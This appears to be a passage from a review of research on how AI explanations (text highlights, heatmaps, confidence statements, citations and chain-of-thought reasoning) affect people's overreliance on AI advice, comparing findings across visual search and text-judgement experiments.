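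Highlights reduced overreliance on the easy biographies. The benefit disappeared as the decisions became harder, and on the hardest ones the highlights may have increased overreliance. The researchers had expected no effect on easy decisions, since people could make those without help. A plausible explanation is that someone who is fairly sure a biography describes a teacher can immediately see that the AI relied on a misleading word, while someone unsure whether it describes a professor or a psychologist may take the highlighted words as a reason to agree with the AI.

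With only 14 biographies, a few unusual ones could have shaped the trend. The score measures how much people disagree, not how often they are wrong, so a biography that misled everyone in the same way would count as easy.

These results seem to contradict the visual search studies, in which heatmaps did best on complex tasks and correctly placed boxes helped more when faults were harder to see. The difference can largely be explained by the tasks being hard in different ways. A scratched chocolate bar is hard to find among 81, but people can usually see the scratch once they look at the bar, so a heatmap helps by showing them where to look. With an ambiguous biography, all the evidence is already in view and the difficulty is deciding what it means, which highlights don't help with. Zhang and colleagues draw the same distinction between their biographies and the mazes of Vasconcelos and colleagues,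 which took effort but always had one clear solution.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Zhang and colleagues looked only at cases where the AI was wrong, whereas overall performance in a search task mostly reflects cases where it is right. An explanation could therefore increase overreliance on hard cases and still raise average accuracy. The chocolate experiment showed both effects, since in the harder version correct boxes helped more and misplaced boxes did more harm.

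This reasoning also casts doubt on the rise in trust with clearer heatmaps in the drowsiness task. People could see the whole face, so the hard part was deciding whether the person was drowsy, not finding where to look. A clear heatmap might have made people more comfortable with the AI's answers without helping them decide. To test the distinction properly, researchers would have to vary both kinds of difficulty in one experiment, for example by hiding either obvious or ambiguous faults among a few bars or many.

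### Confidence, sources and reasoning in language models

Language models such as ChatGPT can produce similar explanations in words, including statements of confidence, links to sources, and written reasoning steps, often called a chain of thought. There is much less experimental evidence on these than on heatmaps.

Only three of the 33 studies reviewed by Abramson and colleagues examined how an AI expresses confidence. One compared wordings such as "I'm not sure, but…" and "The answer is…". Another showed people the same answers with different confidence scores. A third showed clearly right and clearly wrong answers, each with and without an expression of confidence. This is the best of the three designs for testing whether confidence helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. All three studies used simulated AI systems, so they can show how people react to confidence but not whether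 a real model sounds confident when it is right.

A language model's statement of confidence is part of the text it generates and may not match how often the model is correct. A mismatch could mislead people in the same way as an inaccurate confidence score.

The verification account predicts that cited sources should help, since a reader can open the source and see whether it supports the answer. The account based on the effort of checking predicts less benefit, because opening and reading a source takes time. This second account better fits the experiment in which physicians gave up their own right answers far more often when a language model's wrong advice came with a citation. They seem to have treated the citation as a sign of quality instead of checking it.

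Readers can check the steps of a sum in written reasoning, but may be unable to judge a step that depends on an unfamiliar fact. Reinhard and colleagues note that a generative system can adapt its displayed reasoning as it responds, and call for new types of explanation for such systems. The closest evidence comes from simpler text explanations, which hardly helped people with no experience of AI tell right suggestions about student dropouts from wrong ones. A chain of thought, like a heatmap, can be easy to follow without accurately showing how the system produced its answer.

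The lesson about comparison groups in image tasks applies directly to language models. To learn what a citation or a chain of thought adds, researchers have to compare people who see it with people who see only the model's answer, not with people working without AI. The advantage of heatmaps in visual search carries over less well, because few of the questions people ask a language model can be settled by glancing at a marked spot.

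The closest equivalent would be a link that opens a source at the exact sentence supporting a claim. Checking the claim would be nearly as quick as looking inside a box on a chocolate mould, but the link could fail in the same way. If it leads to the wrong sentence, a reader may reject a true claim because they find no support for it there.
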